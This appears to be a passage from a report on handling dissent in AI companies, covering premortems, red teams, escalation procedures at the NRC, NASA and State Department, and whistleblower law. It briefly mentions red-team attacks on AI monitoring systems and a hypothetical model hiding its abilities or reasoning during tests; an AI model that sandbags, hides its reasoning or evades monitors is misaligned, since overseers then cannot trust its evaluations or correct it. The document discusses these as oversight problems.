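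Both methods also led to better strategic decisions than seeking consensus in studies including a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan. Schweiger and Sandberg examined why in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989). Groups that used either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. The conflict apparently helped groups use what their most capable members knew.

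Experiments have produced mixed results on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task, and those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which tested business students and experienced managers, favoured dialectical inquiry for long-term planning. Its participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with the other methods, contrary to earlier experiments. A company might as well choose the more convenient method, which is devil's advocacy because one critic is easier to find than a second team.

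The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that appointed critics are a poor substitute for sincere ones. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had scripted. Some participants believed a dissenter meant what he wrote, while others believed the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from how sincere he seemed.

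Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. That finding is the basis for the worry that an appointed critic merely reassures a group. In their new experiment, a sincere dissenter did better than three kinds of devil's advocate, judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real belief stimulates other people's thinking and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

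Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (*Productive conflict in group decision making*, 2002) found that genuine disagreement countered this tendency better than devil's advocacy did. The experiment measured how groups searched for information, which is only one part of making a good decision.

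These findings are compatible because Schwenk's review compared an appointed critic with no critic, whereas Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. An appointed critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. False reassurance remains a danger, because a company could appoint a critic for every meeting, record that it had considered objections, and become more confident in a bad plan.

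The chair should first look for someone who actually disagrees with the plan, which is easy once everyone has privately written down their judgement. That person should argue in their own name, because calling them a devil's advocate may weaken their case even if they believe it. If nobody disagrees, the chair can appoint a critic from another team, give them a day to study the evidence, and let them say afterwards if they found the plan sound.

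Companies could also have an AI system raise objections. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups, each with three people in senior roles and one in a junior role. The atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved when an AI system posted its own counterarguments. In another version, the junior member could send the system a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. This increased junior members' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied, possibly because they had to watch their seniors dismiss an argument they could no longer defend openly. AI therefore seems more promising as a source of extra objections than as a way for employees to raise their own anonymously.

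### Imagining that the release has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for use before a project starts. The leader explains the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason in turn until none are left. The manager then uses the list to change the plan. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a guide based on Klein's work, allows about an hour for the exercise.

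The exercise makes it acceptable to raise awkward facts. In a military software project described by Klein, a team member who had been silent pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

Guides to the premortem often claim that it makes people 30% better at identifying risks. In *The premortem*, Collins traces this claim to a misreading of a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were good.

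Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, however, confidence rose most in the group that had imagined failure. That is reasonable if the solutions work, but a premortem could also leave a team more confident in a plan it had barely improved.

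The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, also described by Collins. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams, which had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

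The American nuclear industry has also long used premortems. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by an association of nuclear contractors, examined 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site. They took about three hours each, including up to 20 minutes of silent writing, and identified 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that projects eventually registered, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews. That share may overstate the method's value, because the premortems came first and so had the first chance to pick up the obvious risks. The report also had no comparison group, and people who used the method wrote it.

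EFCOG's practical advice is still useful. It recommends holding the premortem early, when criticism is less likely to sound like blame, and inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. Members of a busy team may also be able to do much of the work alone before they meet. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no difference in confidence between students who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, although its sample of 43 students was too small to rule out a difference.

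Teams may identify a risk without acting on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams. Each team produced about 18 reasons for failure, and one of the main themes was that their games were too complex, but few teams simplified their designs. A company can reduce this problem by ending the premortem with a vote on the three most worrying risks, then writing down what will change and who will change it.

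### Fault-finding teams and written dissent

A premortem depends on what people can imagine, whereas an independent team can run the system and see what happens. The decision-maker gives the team access to the product, a deadline and a question to answer, such as whether the claims agent refuses valid claims. The team reports to the decision-maker and the builders at the same time. The builders respond, and the team tests their fixes.

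METR's three-week attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI were exercises of this kind. Exercises this long have to start well before the decision, and a company should reserve them for risky products.

A fault-finding team also needs members with varied expertise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI companies have come to treat this work as a contest to break a system, and recommends including policy experts, ethicists and people who know the setting in which customers will use the system. A team of security engineers might find many ways to trick the claims agent into paying too much but miss that it wears down honest customers. The paper rightly adds that a company need not address every risk the team finds, but someone then has to record which risks the company accepted.

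Written dissent covers disagreements that remain after the discussion. The objector writes down what she expects to go wrong, how likely it is and by when, so that people can later check whether she was right. The decision-maker replies to each point, and both documents go in the decision file. NASA has a formal procedure for dissent. A company's lawyers may worry that a written warning will be used against it in court, and managers may discourage such warnings for that reason. But the company would then make decisions with less information so that it would look better if they went wrong.

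The case for written dissent is practical, since the experiments above studied discussion and planning. A one-page objection takes an hour or two to write, and a decision-maker who has to answer it will find it harder to forget or understate.

### "Disagree and commit"

Some arguments will not end in agreement, however well the chair runs the meeting. Many technology companies then ask people to "disagree and commit", which means helping to carry out a decision they argued against. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, recommended this in *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, a letter to shareholders about making decisions quickly. He also wrote that most decisions should be made with about 70% of the information one would like.

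Committing to a decision despite disagreement can save a lot of time. According to PYMNTS, Bezos doubted a proposed Amazon Studios production but approved it anyway, and pointed out how much slower the decision would have been if the team had had to convince him. He also advised escalating disputes early when teams have different goals, because they may otherwise argue until one side gives up. Fortune's *Data Sheet Be Like Jeff Bezos* (2017) quotes him as saying, "Whoever has more stamina carries the decision". Commitment also makes a decision a fairer test of the idea. If half the team works on it reluctantly and it fails, nobody can tell whether the idea or the effort was at fault.

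But in this example the boss gave way to his staff. Bezos could have cancelled the production but chose to trust people who knew more about television. When a junior tester commits to a release that her boss wants, she gives up her objection and gets no authority in return. A company that uses the phrase mainly to get junior staff to commit to their bosses' decisions will teach people that disagreeing is a formality.

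It also matters whether the company can undo the decision. Pollock's *Jeff Bezos on Fast, High Quality Decision-Making* quotes Bezos distinguishing "two-way doors", which a company can go back through, from nearly irreversible decisions that need slow, careful consultation. A quick commitment suits a claims agent that the insurer can switch off the same day, but not a dispute over whether to publish a dangerous model's weights.

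For reversible decisions, the arrangement is fair to the person who loses the argument if it includes three things:

- A named decider. At the software company GitLab, one person gathers evidence, seeks advice and may decide against colleagues' wishes, according to GitLab's *Making Decisions*. Without such a person, people end up committing to whatever the last speaker wanted.
- A record of the objection. People's memories of who warned about what will change once they know how things turned out, and the company needs to learn whose warnings tend to be right.
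- A condition that reopens the question. An older version of GitLab's values allows people to question any past decision as long as they follow it until it changes. A specific condition is better, because the objector can then return to the subject without looking like a bad loser.

Committing to a decision should mean doing the work properly, but it should not require anyone to hide a test result, sign a statement they believe is false or give up the right to escalate.

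### Tests in AI companies

Nearly all this evidence comes from students or general managers. They chose pilots, assessed a flu plan or worked on a business case, usually for an hour or two and with little to lose. Employees of an AI company may speak less freely because they have shares and promotions at stake.

Tests of these methods inside AI companies are hard to find. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) is fairly close in subject, but it tested AI assistance rather than disagreement. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the possible effects of a chatbot companion and of a system for allocating donated kidneys. Help from AI improved the assessments of the chatbot but made little difference to those of the kidney system, where specialist knowledge mattered more. In *AI LEGO* (2025), product managers and designers separately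 reviewed an AI developer's plan for possible harms, but the purpose was to evaluate a planning tool.

A company can reasonably adopt private writing on this evidence, because it takes five minutes and is unlikely to do harm. It should have stronger evidence before spending half a day on dialectical inquiry for every release.

### A 60-minute release meeting

The home insurer's claims agent has been paying small storm claims by itself, and the head of claims now wants it to refuse them too. The team tested it on 150 claims that a handler had judged valid, all from customers with limited English. The agent refused nine of them, or 6%, and the limit for passing is 3%. The head of claims says the handler was wrong about five of the nine, because neglect caused the damage. Without those five, the agent refused 4 of 145 valid claims, or 2.8%, and passes.

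Six people attend the meeting: the chief operating officer, the head of claims, the head of responsible AI, the test lead, a claims handler and a lawyer. The lawyer chairs because the launch date matters least to her. Everyone reads a two-page summary the day before.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The chair confirms that the chief operating officer will decide, and reads out the question: may the agent refuse storm claims of up to £1,000 from Monday? |
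| 5–10 | Everyone silently writes down a vote, the chance that the agent would fail a fair retest, and one fact the others may not know. The chair collects the papers. |
| 10–20 | Each person reads out the fact, starting with the handler and ending with the chief operating officer. The handler says that many of these customers send photographs through a relative's phone, which removes the date, and that the agent seems to treat undated damage as old. |
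| 20–32 | The test lead and the head of claims have four minutes each on the disputed result, followed by four minutes of questions. It turns out that the claims team rechecked only the nine refusals, which could lower the failure rate but never raise it. |
| 32–42 | The chair holds a short premortem: it is December, and the agent has wrongly refused hundreds of claims. People write for three minutes and read out their reasons for seven. |
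| 42–50 | The chair reveals the votes: two for release, three for a limited trial and one for waiting. The test lead, who wants to wait, argues against the trial, and the head of claims explains what a delay would cost. |
| 50–55 | The chief operating officer decides and gives her reasons. |
| 55–60 | The chair types the decision on a shared screen, and the test lead corrects the description of her objection. |

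The discussion has shown that neither figure is reliable. Even if the head of claims is right about all five cases, with a sample of only 145 the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The chief operating officer therefore chooses a trial in which the agent cannot refuse anyone by itself.

| Part of the record | Entry for 5 May |
|---|---|
| Decision | From Monday, the agent may propose refusals in one region but not send them. A handler judges each claim before seeing the agent's proposal. |
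| Decided by | Chief operating officer |
| Reason | The test result is in doubt, and the trial will provide better evidence while people still make every refusal. |
| Objection | The test lead would wait for a new test. Storms are rare in May, so a good result would reveal little about November. |
| Work to do | By 19 May, two handlers who have not seen the agent's answers will judge all 150 claims again. Engineers will correct the treatment of undated photographs. |
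| Trigger for reversal | If handlers would have paid five or more of the first 50 claims the agent proposes to refuse, the head of responsible AI switches off its proposals that day, without another meeting. |
| Expiry | 30 September, before the storm season, unless the chief operating officer makes a new decision |

The test lead has lost the argument, but she helps run the trial, and the expiry date addresses part of her objection. The trigger is also a compromise. If 5% of the agent's proposed refusals are wrong, it would still go off by chance about one time in ten. If 15% are wrong, it would go off about nine times in ten. A limit of three would catch a bad agent more reliably, but it would stop an agent with a 5% error rate nearly half the time.

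## Formal channels for dissent and protection from retaliation

The test lead lost the argument at the insurer's release meeting but won a retest. Suppose she then learns that the two handlers doing the retest have seen the AI agent's answers, which makes the result worthless, and her manager says it is too late to start again. She now needs someone with more authority who must read her objection and answer it by a set date, rather than another well-run meeting.

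### A ladder with deadlines

A company can arrange these people in an escalation sequence. The suggested time limits below are in working days and are shorter when a disputed release is close.

| Rung | What happens | Normal limit | Urgent limit | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Tries to settle the matter in conversation | 2 days | 1 day | Short note of what they agreed, or that they did not |
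| Independent reviewer | Someone outside the product team checks the facts and looks for a solution | 3 days | 1 day | Findings and a proposed fix |
| Panel | Three people who had no part in the decision investigate, one of them from the objector's list | 10 days | 3 days | Report, sent to the objector and the executive together |
| Executive | Accepts or rejects the panel's advice | 3 days | 1 day | Decision, with a reason for each departure from the report |
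| Board committee | Hears an appeal | 5 days | 2 days | Decision, kept in the board's records |
| Regulator | Receives a report directly from the employee | Set by law | Set by law | Depends on the law |

The five internal steps take at most 23 working days, or eight in an urgent case. Most concerns should end at the first or second step. If someone misses a deadline, the concern moves up automatically, so a manager cannot block it by not responding. The test lead can skip any step handled by a person she is complaining about, and she can go to a regulator at any time.

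The company must also decide whether to delay a release while an objection is reviewed. If every objection stopped a launch, one employee could hold up each product for eight days. The company could therefore let the independent reviewer order a hold only when the alleged harm is severe or hard to reverse. The insurer's trial can continue during a review because claims handlers still decide every refusal. A dispute over publishing a dangerous model's weights should stop the release until the board committee has answered.

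A panel takes the most staff time. If three people each spend three days on a case and the reviewer spends one, ten cases a year would take 100 working days, or a little under half of one employee's time. A firm of 50 people could replace the middle stages with one outside adviser.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has the most detailed procedure of this kind. Its staff can refuse to endorse a draft document through a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion. The rules that the NRC (2023) adopted for these opinions expect the employee to try an informal discussion first, then set a target for each step:

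1. Screening takes 10 business days. The employee describes the agency's position, her own view and what could happen if the agency ignores it. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and may name possible panel members.
2. The programme manager has 10 days to try for a quick settlement, usually by bringing the employee and the decision-maker together.
3. The agency has 10 days to form a panel, normally of three people. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and nobody on the panel should have authority over the employee.
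4. The panel has 75 days to investigate and report. It first writes a summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it, so that it does not answer a question she never asked. It should ignore her motives and qualifications.
5. The decision-maker has 30 days to reply to her in writing, with reasons.

The targets add up to 135 business days, or about six months. The employee then has 15 days to appeal to the agency's top official or to the commissioners, who aim to answer within another 77 days. With an appeal, the process could take more than ten months. Meanwhile, the employee still has to do any work that follows from the disputed decision, so the procedure is a formal version of "disagree and commit".

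The panel only advises, and the head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. That person may be reluctant to admit that the office was wrong. The appeal partly corrects for this, but contractors cannot use it. The programme also does not accept anonymous opinions. An employee who wants to hide her name can ask a manager to submit the opinion for her, though the agency warns that it may not be able to keep her identity secret.

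NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of reprisal with mixed results. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but it barely moved after 2009. About 62% said they would be willing to use the formal procedures. About 15% said they would not, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. A third of all employees thought using the procedures harmed a person's career.

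People who had used these channels gave a worse account. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters of those surveyed reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These surveys covered few people, because few file objections, and those with a grievance are more likely to respond. However, in 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several objectors had received lower ratings in the period right after they filed, but could not show that the objections were the cause.

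The NRC had written deadlines, a ban on reprisals and an appeal, yet a sizeable minority of its staff still expected to suffer for using the procedure. A good procedure may therefore not be enough to remove the fear of using it, but a company could at least check what happens to objectors. Someone outside their reporting line could compare their ratings, bonuses and assignments with those of similar colleagues for two years after each case, and ask the manager to explain any fall.

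Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures for handling dissent, drawing on interviews, surveys and earlier reviews. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who had to respond mostly complained about how long the procedures took. Harrison recommended matching the effort to the importance of the issue, keeping the procedures open to everyone who could already use them, and considering an ombudsman. This skilled go-between would help settle disputes early and ask people afterwards about their experience of the process. NASA, Pfizer and the US Food and Drug Administration each had one.

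In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for resolving differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the program's two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, and that the agency had often missed the old target. Staff assigned to a case now work on it full time instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. The agency also checks whether it has already answered the same objection and uses a screening tool to rank each one by its importance to safety.

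Full-time attention is the change most worth copying, because a case that needs two weeks of work can easily take six months when three busy people share it. The NRC had tried the new targets on only two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. That is too few to show much about how long a hard technical dispute will take. The screening tool also adds a weak point, because someone must judge how serious a warning is before anyone has investigated it. An AI company that copies the tool should let the objector challenge a low ranking.

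### NASA

NASA's Formal Dissent procedure was called the "Dissenting Opinion" process until 2020, according to the agency's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). When colleagues make a decision, NASA's governance policy (2023) lets a team member agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent.

A dissenter must ask the agency to record her objection and resolve it through the procedure. She and the people she disagrees with then write down together the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They present this jointly to the next level of management. If she is dissatisfied with the answer, she can appeal level by level up to the Administrator, who runs the agency. Anyone who rejects the dissent on the way up must explain why to her and to the managers above.

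The joint statement is a clever step that takes little effort. At the insurer, the test lead and the head of claims would have to agree in writing that the handlers had seen the agent's answers. They would then disagree only about whether that matters, which an executive can decide in half an hour. The joint statement also prevents a manager from summarising the objection badly before passing it on.

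At NASA, specialists in engineering, safety and health called Technical Authorities oversee projects and help dissenters through the process. NASA appoints and funds them separately from the projects, so a project manager cannot cut the budget of someone helping a dissenter. Projects also need their formal agreement before accepting a risk to safety or mission success. But the policy requires only a "timely" review and sets no deadline in days, which is a serious omission when a launch date is approaching.

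The Starliner test flight shows the limits of the procedure. In June 2024 several thrusters failed as Boeing's new capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and their planned eight-day visit lasted months. According to Aerospace America, NASA's investigators reported in February 2026 that the agency's wish for two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns. Michigan Public (2026) quotes NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying arguments over how to bring the crew home "deteriorated into unprofessional conduct". He also blamed more than 30 launch attempts for schedule pressure and tired decision-making.

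NASA eventually chose the cautious option and brought the capsule back empty, so the people who doubted the capsule were heard, at least on the last and most important question. But a written right to appeal to the Administrator had not stopped leaders from becoming too tolerant of risk beforehand. A dissent procedure handles one decision at a time, and these leaders had wanted the second supplier for years.

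### The State Department

American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel since the Vietnam War. According to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, the department's first instructions, in November 1971, did not oblige anyone to act on a dissent. The chair of an internal discussion forum objected and asked for an office that would pass messages to senior officials and answer each recommendation. The department formally created the channel in April 1972 and put its Policy Planning Staff in charge.

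An employee who disagrees with a policy writes a message explaining why. The planning staff must acknowledge it within two working days and send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). She can ask the staff to share it with more or fewer people. The State Department's rules (1998) limited the channel to American citizens employed by the department and a few related agencies, and so excluded contractors.

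Dissent messages at the US State Department seldom seem to change policy, though the department keeps them secret, so outsiders can't be sure. The best-known example is a 1971 telegram, sent before the dissent channel formally existed. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and 20 of his staff protested against American silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The policy did not change, and the government recalled Blood.

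POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a government watchdog's comparison of federal agencies, helps explain the difference between the State Department's channel and the NRC's. Some agencies, including the State Department, only make sure that leaders know about a disagreement. Others investigate and reach a conclusion, mostly where the dispute is technical. A panel of engineers can find out whether a pipe is likely to crack, but no panel can settle a policy question such as whether the United States should support an ally.

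AI companies have both kinds of dispute. Whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon is largely a technical question, so a panel should investigate it. Whether the company should sell to the military or train a larger model depends more on values. In disputes over values, a guaranteed reply from an executive may be the most an employee can expect, and the company should tell her so at the start. If it promises an investigation but sends only a polite letter, she will reasonably conclude that the channel is for show. POGO found few public cases of either kind in which dissent led to a change.

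### Toyota's cord

All three procedures deal with disagreements that can wait for days. Toyota's assembly workers have a faster option. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. The two try to fix the problem while the car keeps moving. If they can't fix it before the car reaches the end of the work area, that part of the line stops. The worker doesn't have to prove there is a fault before pulling the cord, and managers treat a pull as useful information about the process.

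The system works because most pulls never stop the line, and those that do usually stop it for only a few minutes. The fault is also easy to see, and it becomes more expensive to fix as other workers build more of the car around it.

AI development has only a few moments like this. Staff can pause a training run and restart it from a saved copy, or freeze a gradual release at 10% of users without taking the product away from anyone. OpenAI requires on-call staff to pause an activity unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes. This is close to Toyota's system, except that an automatic alert starts the process. A true equivalent would let any employee or contractor trigger the same check.

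Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff and each triggers one check a year. If every check stopped the main training run for half an hour, the run would lose 500 hours, or nearly 6% of the year. If the on-call engineer settled nine out of ten checks without stopping the run, the loss would fall to 50 hours. The developer could probably tolerate that, and could measure the actual loss in a trial.

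The cord works much less well for a doubt that takes weeks to investigate. A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities during tests cannot confirm it in 30 minutes, and the on-call engineer will be tempted to call it a false alarm. The check on such a doubt should end with either an explanation or a case on the ladder, and the person who raised the doubt should be able to choose the ladder.

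### Internal reports and later lawsuits

The best-known evidence on whether reporting systems help a company comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020). They obtained more than a million reports that employees of American listed companies had made through systems run by NAVEX, the largest supplier, and compared how heavily staff used each system with what later happened to the company.

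Companies with more hotline reports had fewer legal problems afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% lower settlement costs over the next three years. This contradicts the common belief among executives that a busy hotline is a sign of a bad company.

The finding doesn't show that reports prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that. Every company in the data had bought a system from the same supplier, so the study compares heavy use with light use and provides little evidence about having no system. Most of the reports concerned ordinary workplace matters such as harassment, theft or accounting. Lawsuits are a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a developer could go ten years without one and then release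 a model that causes a disaster.

A board can reasonably worry when its company has 3,000 employees and no reports, but it should not set a target for the number of reports. Harrison made the same point about the NRC, where the count could rise or fall for good reasons or bad ones.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

AI companies paid little public attention to such systems until May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed the terms OpenAI had been giving to departing staff. To keep their shares, they had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and they could not disclose that agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, had refused to sign, giving up what he said was most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the terms.

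In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

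The letter's main argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many AI risks involve no crime.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, in which it provides an anonymous hotline and promises not to retaliate. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy let staff report possible breaches of that policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to directors if the report was about the officer. Anthropic also promised in the policy that no exit agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement existed.

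Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff, and Microsoft and Meta have similar codes. All three companies accept anonymous reports and forbid retaliation. American law requires listed companies to take anonymous reports about accounting, and these companies' codes also cover other breaches of law or company rules. Google goes further in its code and tells staff to speak up about anything they think isn't right.

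All five companies address anonymity and retaliation. They differ more in what counts as a concern and who investigates it. Anthropic's channel was the most specific to AI safety, but a report had to allege that the company had broken its own policy. A researcher who thought the policy was too weak would have needed another route. All five companies investigate mainly internally, which suits a complaint about expenses better than a claim that the chief executive is about to release a dangerous model. None had publicly promised staff anything like the NRC's panel, with a member chosen from the objector's own list and a written appeal.

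Outside ratings reveal little about how the channels work. In July 2025 the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. It did not grade Microsoft. The grades cover many subjects besides whistleblowing and depend heavily on what companies disclose. OpenAI got credit for publishing its policy, but in October 2026 it faced a public dispute over whether it had dismissed three safety researchers for doing their jobs.

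### California, Europe and the federal bill

In September 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named whistleblower protection as a key way to find out what developers do, alongside outside evaluation and published information. The legislature included whistleblower protection in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

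SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish or silence a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. She may take it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague able to investigate or correct the problem.

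Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses. Software can keep the reporter anonymous during these updates by providing a password-protected mailbox where investigators leave questions and replies.

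An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof helps her a great deal, because a manager can nearly always find some fault in an employee's work.

The law's main weakness is its definition of "covered employee", which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the red team plainly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices that someone has switched off the monitoring may not, and a contractor who labels training data does not. Yet people like these are often the first to see a problem. A developer can easily fix this by opening its reporting channel to everyone who works for it and promising them all the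 same protection from retaliation.

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, with full effect from August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Employees may also go straight to the authorities. If a company punishes someone after a report, it must prove that it had another reason.

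Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to promoting what it calls a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year, anonymously surveying them on whether they feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. The surveys are useful because a company can hear from staff who have never filed a report.

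The United States had no equivalent federal law when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and neither chamber had passed it by the end of that year. The bill would cover employees and independent contractors nationwide, at ordinary companies as well as frontier developers. It would protect those who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers who lost their jobs for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not require workers to waive these rights.

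### When a danger is legal

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer thinks a test for biological risks is too easy. The company has followed its published framework, and no law sets a minimum standard for the test. Under a typical American whistleblower law, she has nothing to report, because nobody has broken a rule. If she complains and loses her job, her employer can say it dismissed her over a professional disagreement.

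SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger without alleging a crime, provided she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic as the law defines it. But early warnings are seldom specific. She may know only that a safety test missed something last time and that nobody has looked again. She would have to judge whether a court would find that enough, and she would risk her career if she were wrong.

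California's SB 53 does not cover harms below the catastrophic threshold. A designer who thinks that a chatbot makes lonely teenagers more dependent on it could have no claim under the law, even if she is right and the problem affects a million users. The European rules would help her only if she could connect the problem to a breach of the AI Act or another law that the directive covers.

British law shows that a broader rule can work. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law, as long as they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. The home insurer's test lead might be protected if a wrongly refused claim left a family living under an unsafe roof, but probably not if the only harm were a late payment.

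Without waiting for legislation, a company can promise in every employment contract to protect anyone who honestly raises a concern about serious harm through its formal channels, even if the conduct is legal and the concern turns out to be wrong. Lawyers may object that poor performers will file concerns to avoid dismissal, and some will. The company can still dismiss them for reasons it recorded before the concern arrived, provided that someone outside their reporting line agrees. That check would take a few hours per case, and it would also catch managers who start finding fault with an employee only after she raises a concern.

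## Public dissent, confidentiality and dismissal

Safety staff often talk to people outside the company as part of their work, without making a complaint. A researcher who suspects that a model has begun to hide its reasoning may want to ask an outside evaluator how to test for this, or ask someone at a rival developer whether its models do the same. She may also need to tell colleagues on other teams, though the company keeps each team's projects secret from the others.

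A company has good reasons to limit what an employee studying a safety problem can discuss with people outside it. To explain the problem, she may have to describe how the company trained the model, and a competitor could copy the method. Details of a gap in the company's monitoring would help an attacker. Directors will also write less frankly about risks if they expect their memos to circulate. But if the company forbids all outside contact, she will have less help studying the problem. If it has no clear rule, she will have to guess what she may say.

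### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. The same day, the company said that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Early coverage, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), reported allegations that the three had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not identify the organisation or the information.

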